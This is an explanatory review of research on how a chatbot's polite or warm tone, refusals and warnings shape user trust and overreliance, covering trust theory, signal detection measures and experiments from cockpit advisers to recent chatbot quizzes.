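# How Polished Tone and Safety Behavior Shape User Trust in Model Correctness

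## What does it mean to trust a model more than its answers deserve?

Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study trust in AI systems by asking when people believe the systems' output, when they act on it, and how often they are right to do so. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widened the subject because they answer in sentences, which can be curt or courteous, hesitant or sure. The model may also refuse some requests and add warnings when answering others. A user who cannot check an answer may judge it by its manner instead.

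Suppose two versions of a chatbot are asked how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One replies, "Ten days." The other says that it is sensible to ask before eating leftovers, that cooked rice keeps safely for up to ten days in a sealed container, and that anyone who feels unwell afterwards should see a doctor. Both are equally wrong, since food-safety agencies advise eating it within a few days at most. Should the second reply's tone and safety advice make a reader trust its answer more?

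A chatbot's polite, careful wording is evidence that an answer is right only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If the chatbot words everything the same way, its tone offers no such evidence. Judging an answer by its wording is more reasonable with people, because someone who takes trouble over a reply has often taken trouble over the facts. Users seem to carry this habit over to chatbots. Checking a long answer also takes effort, and *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that users often treat fluency, length and speed as stand-ins for accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk as "conflating stylistic polish with epistemic reliability".

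### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, process plants and similar systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat reliance as a behavior, and connect it to trust with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow.

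People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A cautious person may trust the chatbot and still look the answer up, while a hungry one may eat the rice without having formed any view of the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on a model to save time or reduce workload, so reliance does not rise in proportion to trust.

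Papers still differ in how they use "reliance." *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) keeps the older division between trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable action. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses "reliance" for a willingness or intent to rely, and reports subjective reliance alongside a count of how often participants used the AI's predictions. Two studies can therefore both report "reliance" even if one measures self-reported intent and the other measures behavior. The older division is more useful. It uses "trust" for the attitude, which researchers usually measure with ratings, and "reliance" for the act, such as adopting an answer without checking it.

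Overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases a language model had made up. Underreliance is rejecting an answer that is right. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how accurate the system is on the task at hand. (Model calibration, by contrast, is how closely the confidence a model states or computes matches how often it is right.) Lee and See describe two other ways trust can fit a system badly. Trust has poor resolution when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. It lacks specificity when a person trusts all parts of a system equally even though they differ in quality. A chatbot makes the second mistake easy because it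 answers questions about grammar, tax and leftover rice in the same voice.

Trusting a model more than its answers deserve means expecting it to be right more often than it is. Detecting this takes a run of answers, some right and some wrong, because accepting a single wrong answer doesn't show that trust was too high. Passi and colleagues discuss an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure and takes the system's answer acts sensibly, even on the rare occasion when that answer is wrong. Accepting the wrong answer is overreliance if judged by its outcome, but not if judged by the person's strategy.

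### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three processes by which people come to trust. The first is analytic, or reasoning from evidence. A user who has checked twenty of the chatbot's cooking answers and found two wrong can roughly estimate the chance that the next one is wrong. The second is analogical, or judging by category. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title, and they can sort machines in the same way. Lee and See single out etiquette here. When software has the manners of a competent professional, people may infer that it performs like one, and they will expect the wrong thing if it doesn't belong in that category. The third process is feeling. "People not only think about trust, they also feel it", they write, and in their model feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. The longer rice answer gives a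 user almost no evidence to reason from, but plenty to prompt trust by category or feeling.

People look for three qualities in whoever they trust, according to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which condensed a long list from earlier research. Ability is the set of skills that makes someone effective in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. In the paper's example, a well-meaning workplace mentor who lacks ability may not know who in the organization should hear what, and can do real harm to the career of the person they want to help.

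Courtesy and safety behavior mostly signal benevolence and integrity. A chatbot that thanks the user and asks after their health seems kind, and one that declines to help with something dangerous seems principled. But answering correctly how long rice keeps depends mainly on ability. Integrity also matters somewhat, since a source that lies is less reliable, but an honest source can still be wrong.

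Mayer and colleagues were writing about people, and their definition of trust assumes a party that seems to act by choice. Lee and See recognized that this is hard to apply to automation, which has no intentions and so no benevolence of its own, though it does embody its designers' purposes. They also noted that people may attribute motives to machines as the machines take on human traits such as speech, and chatbots have taken on many more of these traits.

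The theory leaves open how courtesy would lead a user to accept a wrong answer. A user who finds the chatbot kind might come to think it more able as well. Or overall trust might rise without any change in perceived ability, because in this theory trust depends on all three grounds together and on how trusting the user is to begin with. This matters for interpreting experiments, because a participant who gives a courteous chatbot a higher trust rating may think it better-meaning but no more accurate.

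### What "polished" runs together

The word covers at least seven features, and each could affect users differently:

- Courtesy consists of greetings, thanks, apologies and politeness markers, the words that soften a statement to spare the listener's self-image ("you may want to consider").
- Warmth is the friendliness and good intent that users perceive, whether from greetings, praise, empathy or emojis. A reply can be courteous and cold.
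- Confidence is how sure the wording sounds. Epistemic markers such as "I'm certain" or "it might be" convey it or take it away, and a bare assertion conveys it too.
- Fluency is correct, well-organized prose that reads easily.
- Refusals come in two kinds. In a harm refusal the system declines because answering could hurt someone; in a knowledge refusal it declines because it lacks a reliable answer.
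- Warnings tell the user about a danger or a limit, like the advice to see a doctor.
- The absence of offensive text is harder to see, since users notice it mainly when it fails.

These features do not all relate to the same ground for trust. Confidence and fluency are cues to ability, and Ibrahim and colleagues classify assertive phrasing, a confident tone, citations and structured responses as "expert mimicry". Well-judged knowledge refusals also make the model's remaining answers more accurate on average, because the model declines questions it would have answered wrongly. Harm refusals have no such link to accuracy, so a model's refusal to explain how to make a poison is no evidence that its answer about rice is correct. The features do not always increase together either. For example, "Ten days." is the blunter of the two answers and arguably the more confident.

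Polished tone and safety behavior often appear together because developers shape both during post-training. This stage comes after a model has first learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. It includes harmlessness training, which teaches the model to avoid dangerous, offensive or otherwise harmful output.

### Readier to accept, or better at judging?

Suppose a user sees 200 answers from a chatbot, half of them right, and accepts 90 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. The developer then changes the chatbot's tone. On 200 similar answers, the user now accepts 95 of the right ones and 75 of the wrong ones. The change is neither simply an improvement nor simply a failure of judgment, because the user accepts more right answers and more wrong ones.

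Signal detection theory separates two things that such counts mix: sensitivity, which is how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones, and acceptance bias, which is how readily the user accepts answers regardless of their quality. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a parallel from memory research. Hypnosis sometimes improves recall but also increases the number of false memories, so it may be making people readier to report a memory without improving their memory.

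Under signal detection theory, each answer seems more or less believable to the user, who accepts those above some threshold. Right answers seem more believable than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations; when it is zero, the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Bias is measured by the criterion c, the distance of the user's threshold from the neutral point midway between the averages. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting answers.

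Both are calculated from H, the share of right answers that users accept, and F, the share of wrong answers that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into the matching position on a normal curve.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Before the change, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.60) is 0.253, which gives a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77. Afterwards, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.75) is 0.674.

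| | Old tone | New tone |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.77 | −1.16 |

Sensitivity has barely moved, and with only 100 answers of each kind a drop of 0.06 is well within chance. The criterion has moved by 0.39. The user has become readier to accept, and no better at judging. (The separation is clean only if believability follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, an assumption that, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, plain yes-or-no choices cannot test.)

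Whether the new tone harms this user depends on how often the chatbot is right. With the new tone, the user accepts 5 more of every 100 right answers and 15 more of every 100 wrong ones. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the user benefits once the chatbot is right more than three-quarters of the time. But the two mistakes are often not equally bad. For example, eating spoiled rice is worse than throwing away good rice.

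People sometimes start out leaning towards rejecting an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formulas to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Putting those pooled rates into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means that people discriminated poorly and leaned towards rejecting. These figures are not comparable with those in the rice-chatbot example, because they leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Most of the advice was also just a label or a probability, with almost no tone. Still, where people lean towards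 rejecting a fairly accurate adviser, a manner that made them readier to accept its advice could improve their decisions while also increasing overreliance.

The basic test of presentation is to show people a mix of right and wrong answers, vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed, and see whether people accept more of the wrong answers. If they accept more of the right answers too, they have probably become more biased toward accepting answers in general. If they accept more wrong answers but no more right ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

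Holding content fixed is difficult. The two rice answers would not work as a test pair, because the longer one also mentions a sealed container and gives some medical advice, and a user might reasonably give weight to either. Changing "it is" to "it might be" changes the claim as well as the tone. Refusals are the hardest case because they contain no answer to hold fixed, so an experimenter can only study how users judge the surrounding answers.

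## Did courteous machines win unearned trust before chatbots?

Researchers studied manners between people and machines well before chatbots could hold a conversation. Many started from the claim in *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) that people apply the same social rules to computers and television as to one another. If so, a polite computer should get some of the goodwill that a polite colleague gets, and perhaps some of the same benefit of the doubt.

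### People being polite to computers

The classic experiment for this claim tested whether users were polite to a computer, not whether a polite computer won their trust. People tend to rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. In the experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.5 from the others. Each group had only about ten people.

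Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people respond to social cues automatically, even from a machine they know has no feelings. They reported such responses in every group they tested, including technology experts, and thought that people were unaware of responding this way.

Later tests have often failed to find these effects. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants and the original scripts, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. (The theory is often called CASA, for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that the first participants were responding to a novelty, since few people in the early 1990s had met a computer that behaved socially. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength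 of the CASA effect* fits this suggestion, because adults under 30 showed no social response to computers while people aged 43 to 51 still did. The original experiment may also have exaggerated the effect because it was small. Heyselaar adds that recent participants may have been polite on both machines because they assumed that networked computers share their answers.

Researchers also thought that people applied the social rule of returning favors to computers. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012), a computer gave 54 students either relevant or useless help with a survival puzzle, then asked them to rank colors by brightness for its benefit. The students who had received relevant help ranked no more colors than the rest. People still respond socially to chatbots to some extent. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* found that a human-sounding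 style increased users' sense of a social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than in the 2019 study it repeated.

People can also be kind about a computer without believing it. Gerritsen and colleagues describe an early study that comes closer to measuring trust, in which users rated equally competent computers differently if one paid compliments. Drivers in *Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles* likewise rated polite vehicles as more sociable and more trustworthy. But one of the polite strategies was to give a reason for a request, which provides information as well as courtesy. The experiments also measured drivers' perceptions, not how much they relied on the vehicles.

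### An adviser that waited its turn

Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, varied etiquette and accuracy in the same experiment. They chose automation with no face, voice or personality, in work where a failure can be fatal, because people often assume that manners don't matter there.

Sixteen participants, some of them pilots, steered a flight simulator with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated adviser monitored the engines and displayed advice on what to check. In a typical message, they read that one engine reading was nearing its yellow zone, that they should also check the exhaust temperature, and that an engine might have flamed out. The adviser was correct on either 6 or 8 of every 10 malfunctions.

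"Etiquette" in this experiment meant timing. With good etiquette, the system gave a five-second warning before its advice, gave no advice if the participant was already making the right check, and held the next prompt until the participant had finished. With bad etiquette, it gave advice without warning, even when the participant was already following it, and issued the next prompt too soon. One participant said, "I hated it when it kept interrupting me".

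Participants correctly diagnosed significantly more malfunctions when the adviser was more accurate and when it had good etiquette. They did almost as well with an adviser that had good etiquette and 60% accuracy as with one that had bad etiquette and 80% accuracy. Their trust ratings also rose with accuracy and good etiquette.

The interruptions in the main experiment might have done harm simply by breaking people's concentration. To test this, Parasuraman and Miller ran four more participants with general reminders, such as a message not to forget the engines, which either interrupted what the participant was doing or did not. The system's accuracy still affected diagnosis and trust, but intrusiveness affected neither. They inferred that the earlier interruptions did harm because they rudely nagged people to do what they were already doing.

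This control is weak because four participants are too few to rule out a real effect of intrusiveness. A general reminder is also easier to ignore, as Parasuraman and Miller acknowledge. Someone who gets a specific instruction in the middle of a check has to read it and compare it with what they are doing, which takes time whether or not the instruction feels rude.

### Did good manners compensate for bad advice?

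Parasuraman and Miller wrote that their results support the idea that "good automation etiquette can compensate for low automation reliability". Others have since made stronger claims, including Quinn (2018), who writes in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* that good etiquette overcame the effect of reliability on performance, and that participants relied less on the rude adviser. But Parasuraman and Miller report diagnosis scores and trust ratings, with no separate measure of reliance.

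Even the diagnosis scores only weakly support the claim that courtesy can "compensate" for low reliability. Scores did not differ significantly between the courteous adviser that was right 60% of the time and the rude one that was right 80% of the time, but with 16 participants the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The scores also combine malfunctions on which the adviser was right with those on which it was wrong, so they cannot show whether people accepted more wrong advice.

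Suppose a pilot with the rude 60% adviser diagnoses six of ten malfunctions correctly: four of the six where the advice was right and two of the four where it was wrong. With the courteous adviser, the pilot gets seven. That could be five with right advice and two with wrong advice, which involves no more overreliance than before, or six and one, which involves more. The total score therefore doesn't show whether overreliance increased.

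The trust ratings are ambiguous too. Participants trusted the courteous adviser more at the same level of accuracy. That extra trust looks unearned if trust means expecting the advice to be right. But participants also diagnosed more malfunctions with the courteous adviser's help, so it may have deserved the higher rating if trust means expecting help towards a goal, as Lee and See define it.

Parasuraman and Miller anticipated the concern that developers might neglect accuracy as long as a machine "puts on a nice face". They replied that performance and trust were both highest when the adviser was accurate as well as courteous. That gives engineers a good reason to keep improving accuracy, but users could still trust a courteous machine that is often wrong, since good etiquette raised trust in the inaccurate adviser too.

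### When rude machines did better

Follow-up experiments changed the machine's tone or wording, and their results conflict. *The role of automation etiquette and pedigree in automation trust and dependence* (Quinn, Spain and Madhavan, 2009) found that politeness made automation seem more reliable. Perceived reliability is closer to a belief about correctness than a general trust rating is, but the finding does not show that anyone accepted more wrong advice.

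In *Could you be a little nicer?*, De Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009) gave 14 participants a firefighting simulation. An assistant recommended where to send unmanned vehicles and was right 60% or 80% of the time. Participants performed more accurately when its tone of voice was rude. They were least aware of the situation when it was friendly and right only 60% of the time. The friendly voice may have made them less watchful when they most needed to be, but the results are preliminary and the sample is even smaller than Parasuraman and Miller's.

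*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance* reports a much larger experiment by Guyton, Pak and Rovira. Guyton's master's thesis, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, describes it in detail (Guyton, 2021). The analysis covered 204 students, who had ten seconds per trial to find the closest pair of units on a map. Half matched taxis with customers. The other half did the same task as battlefield commanders, matching friendly units with enemy ones, so that mistakes would seem more serious.

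An automated aid helped with the matching, and the experimenters varied how much of the work it did. A standard scheme divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. At stage 2, the aid listed the possible pairs and their distances in random order. At stage 3, it ranked them from best to worst, so a student could take the top one. Every student used both versions, each at 60% and at 80% reliability.

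Etiquette appeared only in the feedback after each trial. The polite version congratulated students on correct answers and apologized when an answer was wrong. The rude version confirmed correct answers curtly and responded to wrong ones with messages such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

Students who received the rude feedback did better in the taxi task (68.9% correct against 64.3%) but not in the battlefield task. They also did slightly better with the stage 3 aid (73.6% against 71.1%), while etiquette made no significant difference at stage 2. Total trust did not differ between good and bad etiquette. Good etiquette scored higher on only one item of the trust questionnaire, which measured students' confidence that they could manage without the aid, so a high score hardly indicates trust in it.

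At stage 3, students reported relying more on the aid when its feedback was rude than when it was polite, rating their reliance at 59.8 and 53 out of 100, respectively. In the published paper, Guyton, Pak and Rovira conclude that bad etiquette can increase reliance and automation bias, the habit of following an automated cue instead of thinking for oneself. This helped performance with the 80% reliable stage 3 aid, whose top suggestion was usually correct. It also increased the students' sense of workload and reduced their confidence in themselves.

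Several things besides rudeness could explain these results. The rude messages were often shorter, and they turned red after mistakes. Guyton suggests they may have kept students alert or made the task seem more important. The differences are also less certain than the thesis implies, because each student saw only one kind of etiquette but the statistics treat each student's four blocks of trials as separate observations.

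### What carries over to chatbots

The findings about interruption barely apply to an ordinary chatbot conversation, where the user asks a question and waits for the reply. Guyton's experiment also didn't put courtesy into the advice itself, unlike the later chatbot experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin. But a machine's manner can change how hard people work and how closely they pay attention, as well as how accurate they believe it is. A change in users' scores in a chatbot experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that they trusted the chatbot more.

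Chatbot users also get less feedback. Guyton's students learned after each of 200 trials whether they had chosen correctly, and could judge the aid by its record. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never find out whether the answer was right, so the chatbot's manner can influence them more.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students radar images for one second each, followed by advice from a target-detection aid. They told some students that the aid was advanced and had superior test scores, and told the others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid reported 50% confidence, students who thought the aid was advanced wrongly reported a target in 68% of the images without one, compared with 58% for students who thought it was obsolete. With clear images, the label made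 no significant difference. Trusting a machine because of its reported test scores is more reasonable than trusting it because of its good manners, but the result suggests that presentation matters more when people cannot judge for themselves.

Machines have also won unearned trust without being courteous. Parasuraman and Miller describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its satellite-navigation antenna frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide, and the display did not make the change obvious. A human navigator would have spoken up, so the crew took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. Chatbot users can make the same mistake when a chatbot sounds equally sure whether or not it has a reliable answer.

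## Do polite and warm chatbots get more wrong answers accepted?

Two experiments have tested this directly by giving people a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers in different tones. In one, students accepted fewer wrong answers from a polite chatbot than from a neutral one, but in the other, adults agreed with more wrong answers when the chatbot was warm. Both results are less certain than they first appear, and the polite tone in the first experiment was quite different from the warm tone in the second.

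### Students who doubted a polite chatbot

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report an experiment with 196 students at a public university and a US military academy. The students took a hard 30-question multiple-choice quiz on subjects such as physics, history and geography. Seventy-six had no help, 68 had a neutral chatbot and 52 had a polite one. The chatbot appeared to be live but displayed prepared answers, 21 of them right and 9 wrong. Each wrong answer matched one of the question's four options, so the researchers could see when a student had believed it.

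Pak and colleagues expected politeness to make students more careful. Guyton, Pak and Rovira had found that students reported relying more on an automated aid when its feedback was rude. Pak and colleagues thought a plain, neutral tone might have a similar effect because it also does nothing to spare the reader's self-image.

Students with the polite chatbot accepted fewer wrong answers than students with the neutral one (reported rates of 0.20 and 0.25). They accepted right answers at rates of 0.62 and 0.64, a difference that could easily be chance. By the signal detection measures, the polite group was slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and slightly less ready to accept answers in general. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the chatbot (5.69 out of 10 for the polite version, 6.03 for the neutral one) or in how they rated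 its answers, so ratings alone would not have shown the effect.

### How many wrong answers did they accept?

In the text, Pak and colleagues describe the reported rates as shares of the right answers and of the wrong answers, but the rates probably measure something else. A note under the results defines them as proportions of trials, which could mean all 30 questions. The quiz scores help determine which definition is right.

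If the rates are shares of each kind of answer, students with the polite chatbot would have accepted 62% of the 21 right answers, for about 13 points, and rejected 80% of the 9 wrong answers, or about 7. Even if they had found the correct option every time they rejected a wrong answer, they would have scored about 20.2 out of 30, or 67%, which is below their actual average of 69%. They probably didn't find it every time, since students without a chatbot got only 39% of the questions right.

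The scores make sense if the rates are shares of all 30 questions. A rate of 0.20 would then mean students accepted 6 of the 9 wrong answers, and 0.25 would mean they accepted 7.5. The table shows all four rates converted this way, with sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) calculated from the results.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 83% | 67% |
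| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.17 | −0.82 |

Pak and colleagues do not give these figures, which are inferred from the author manuscript. The published journal version may contain different numbers or a clearer definition. If the inference is correct, the effect of politeness remains, because dividing every student's rate by the same number does not change the effect's statistical significance. But the interpretation would change considerably, because both groups would have accepted most of what the chatbot told them, right or wrong, and the polite group would have been noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

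Pak and colleagues measured sensitivity and bias with two alternatives to d′ and c that don't assume a normal curve. Putting the printed rates into the formulas for those alternatives gives almost exactly the published values. So if the printed rates are shares of all questions, the published measures also rest on the wrong proportions, and the students whom Pak and colleagues call "conservative" were in fact very ready to accept answers.

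### Politeness or doubt?

The polite wording may also have hinted at which answers were wrong. Pak and colleagues print one example, about who designed Hearst Castle in California. The right answer is the architect Julia Morgan, and the wrong answer credits an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni. The polite version of the wrong answer ends by saying that Fabbroni's forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a student could reasonably read as a sign that the matter is unsettled. The polite version of the right answer ends with praise for the building and contains no such phrase.

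The way the researchers made the polite answers explains how this could happen. They checked that a commercial chatbot knew what politeness markers were, then asked it to rephrase each neutral answer with them. The examples it listed included hedging language and self-effacing remarks such as "I'm not sure if I'm asking this correctly", so it treated some expressions of doubt as a form of politeness. Its first polite version of the Julia Morgan answer also invited further questions, but it dropped the invitation when the researchers asked for a shorter version.

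One example cannot show how many of the 60 polite answers contained such doubtful phrases, or whether the phrases were more common in wrong answers. If they were, students might have become better at spotting wrong answers largely because of these phrases rather than the politeness. If the phrases were equally common in right and wrong answers, they would have made students more cautious about both.

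Pak and colleagues suggest that politeness made students pay more attention. The polite group rated the task more mentally demanding than the neutral group did (4.71 compared with 3.75). But the polite answers were also 8 to 10 words longer on average, and the printed examples are stiff and awkward, such as beginning an encyclopedia entry with "With respect." Students may have worked harder because the text was harder to read. Pak and colleagues also consider whether a polite chatbot was a novelty, but they doubt that two politeness markers per answer would seem very new. They checked the markers by asking the chatbot which ones it had used, and do not report asking students whether the answers seemed polite.

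### Adults who agreed with a warm chatbot

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, controlled the content of the answers more carefully. They recruited 199 adults online to answer six obscure factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. On the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants.

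About half the participants saw a neutral chatbot and the rest saw a warm one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also chat with the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI systems. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

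Participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. Warmth about doubled the odds of agreeing (0.72 in log-odds, p = .030). For instance, someone who would agree with a neutral chatbot's wrong answer half the time would agree with a warm chatbot's about two-thirds of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a very small increase in the odds to an almost fourfold one.

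Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong. They argue that participants who have found conflicting information are uncertain, and a friendly tone makes them more likely to side with the chatbot. But warmth had almost the same estimated effect on right answers (0.66, p = .057). The p-value for wrong answers was just below the usual significance threshold and the one for right answers just above it, which is no evidence that the two effects differ. The simpler explanation is that warmth made people readier to agree with the chatbot in general (their acceptance bias, in signal detection terms) and barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity).

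Even this general effect is uncertain. When Yazan and colleagues analyzed right and wrong answers together, which doubled the number of observations, the effect of warmth on agreement was 0.47 (p = .077). They also tested warmth in several other statistical models, covering accuracy and fact-checking, and found no significant effects there. With so many tests, one p-value of .030 is fairly weak evidence, although the researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement.

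The models also adjusted for participants' confidence, their general trust in chatbots, and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its warmth could have influenced the ratings. For example, if warmth made a question seem easier for the chatbot, adjusting for perceived difficulty would hide part of warmth's effect. A plain comparison of how often each group accepted wrong answers would be easier to interpret.

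### More agreement without lower accuracy

Participants agreed with more wrong answers when the chatbot was warm, but their accuracy did not fall significantly, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. These findings can both be true because each question had four options, so someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. If warmth mainly persuaded people who would have been wrong anyway, agreement would rise without much loss of accuracy. The experiment was also too small to rule out a real loss. The estimated effect on accuracy for the questions the chatbot got wrong was negative (−0.29), with a standard error about as large.

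People who accepted more wrong answers may also have accepted more right ones, which could have offset any harm across all six questions. The chatbot was right only half the time, so the same readiness to agree would do less harm with a more accurate chatbot.

Access to the web did not solve the problem. Most participants had fixed habits, with 82 of the 199 consulting ordinary websites on every question and 63 never doing so. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether they checked, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial one. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily turn up support for the chatbot's mistake. For example, one question asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right, and the answer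 depended on a fine distinction between a legal basis for access in Estonia and formal recognition in France.

When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its warmth. Three said it had encouraged their trust, and four saw it as a fault, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues think the others didn't mention warmth because it influenced them without their noticing. But most of them may equally have left it out because it made little difference to them.

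### Can both results be right?

The two experiments contradict each other less than they appear to, because they tested different features. Pak and colleagues added formal, courteous phrases such as "with respect", while Yazan and colleagues added praise, enthusiasm and emojis. A reader could find the formal answers cold and the enthusiastic ones rather impolite. Nobody has yet tested both styles in the same experiment.

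The students in the politeness experiment also found out after each question whether they had answered correctly, so they could learn that the chatbot was wrong almost a third of the time, and perhaps which kinds of answer to suspect. The participants in the warmth experiment had only six questions and, like most chatbot users, could check the answers only against other sources.

The warmth experiment is better evidence about the effect of tone because its warm and neutral answers contained the same facts. Its answers also sound more like those of many chatbots. The politeness experiment found a statistically stronger effect, but its wording may have revealed that some answers were wrong. Both experiments fixed the chatbot's accuracy in advance, so neither measures any extra mistakes that training a model to be warm might cause.

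### When the plain assistant persuaded most

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, found no persuasive advantage for a warm assistant, though one would be expected if warmth generally made people more willing to agree. In the experiment, 407 people in the UK read about Harborview, a fictional city threatened by flooding. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, leaving less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts, then talked to an AI assistant and answered both questions again.

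The assistant gave every participant the same prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers varied how warm its style was and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant. The warm versions greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

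| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (of 100 points) | Approved the budget at first, then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone made it significantly less persuasive, and so did tailoring alone. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth made no significant difference. Participants' decisions varied much less across the styles than their confidence did. Whatever the assistant's style, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and the differences between groups were well within what chance would produce.

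Yazan and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the plain assistant's success but did not test them. Participants may have seen it as cold but competent, which could help in a task that calls for careful judgment. Emojis may have made the warm assistant seem less competent, and praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer and included material irrelevant to the budget.

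The budget task had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people accepted more mistakes. It also had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to the assistant, so it cannot show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. It does show that the effect of warmth in the quiz experiment may not extend to other tasks. The two experiments used similar greetings, praise and emojis, but quiz participants needed a fact they didn't have, while budget participants had to weigh arguments about a fictional decision that had no consequences for them.

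Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed participants' trust in the assistant. The researchers measured two kinds of trust. "Emotional trust" was how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant. "Competent trust" was whether they found it unbiased and honest and thought it had integrity. Despite its name, competent trust is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity than to what they call ability.

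### Does seeming kind make a chatbot seem able?

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found that warmth raised trust ratings, though only slightly compared with competence. They had 115 people, mostly students, talk to chatbots about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. For about half the participants, the researchers told the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, minimal, medium or maximal competence. Each of these participants rated all nine combinations.

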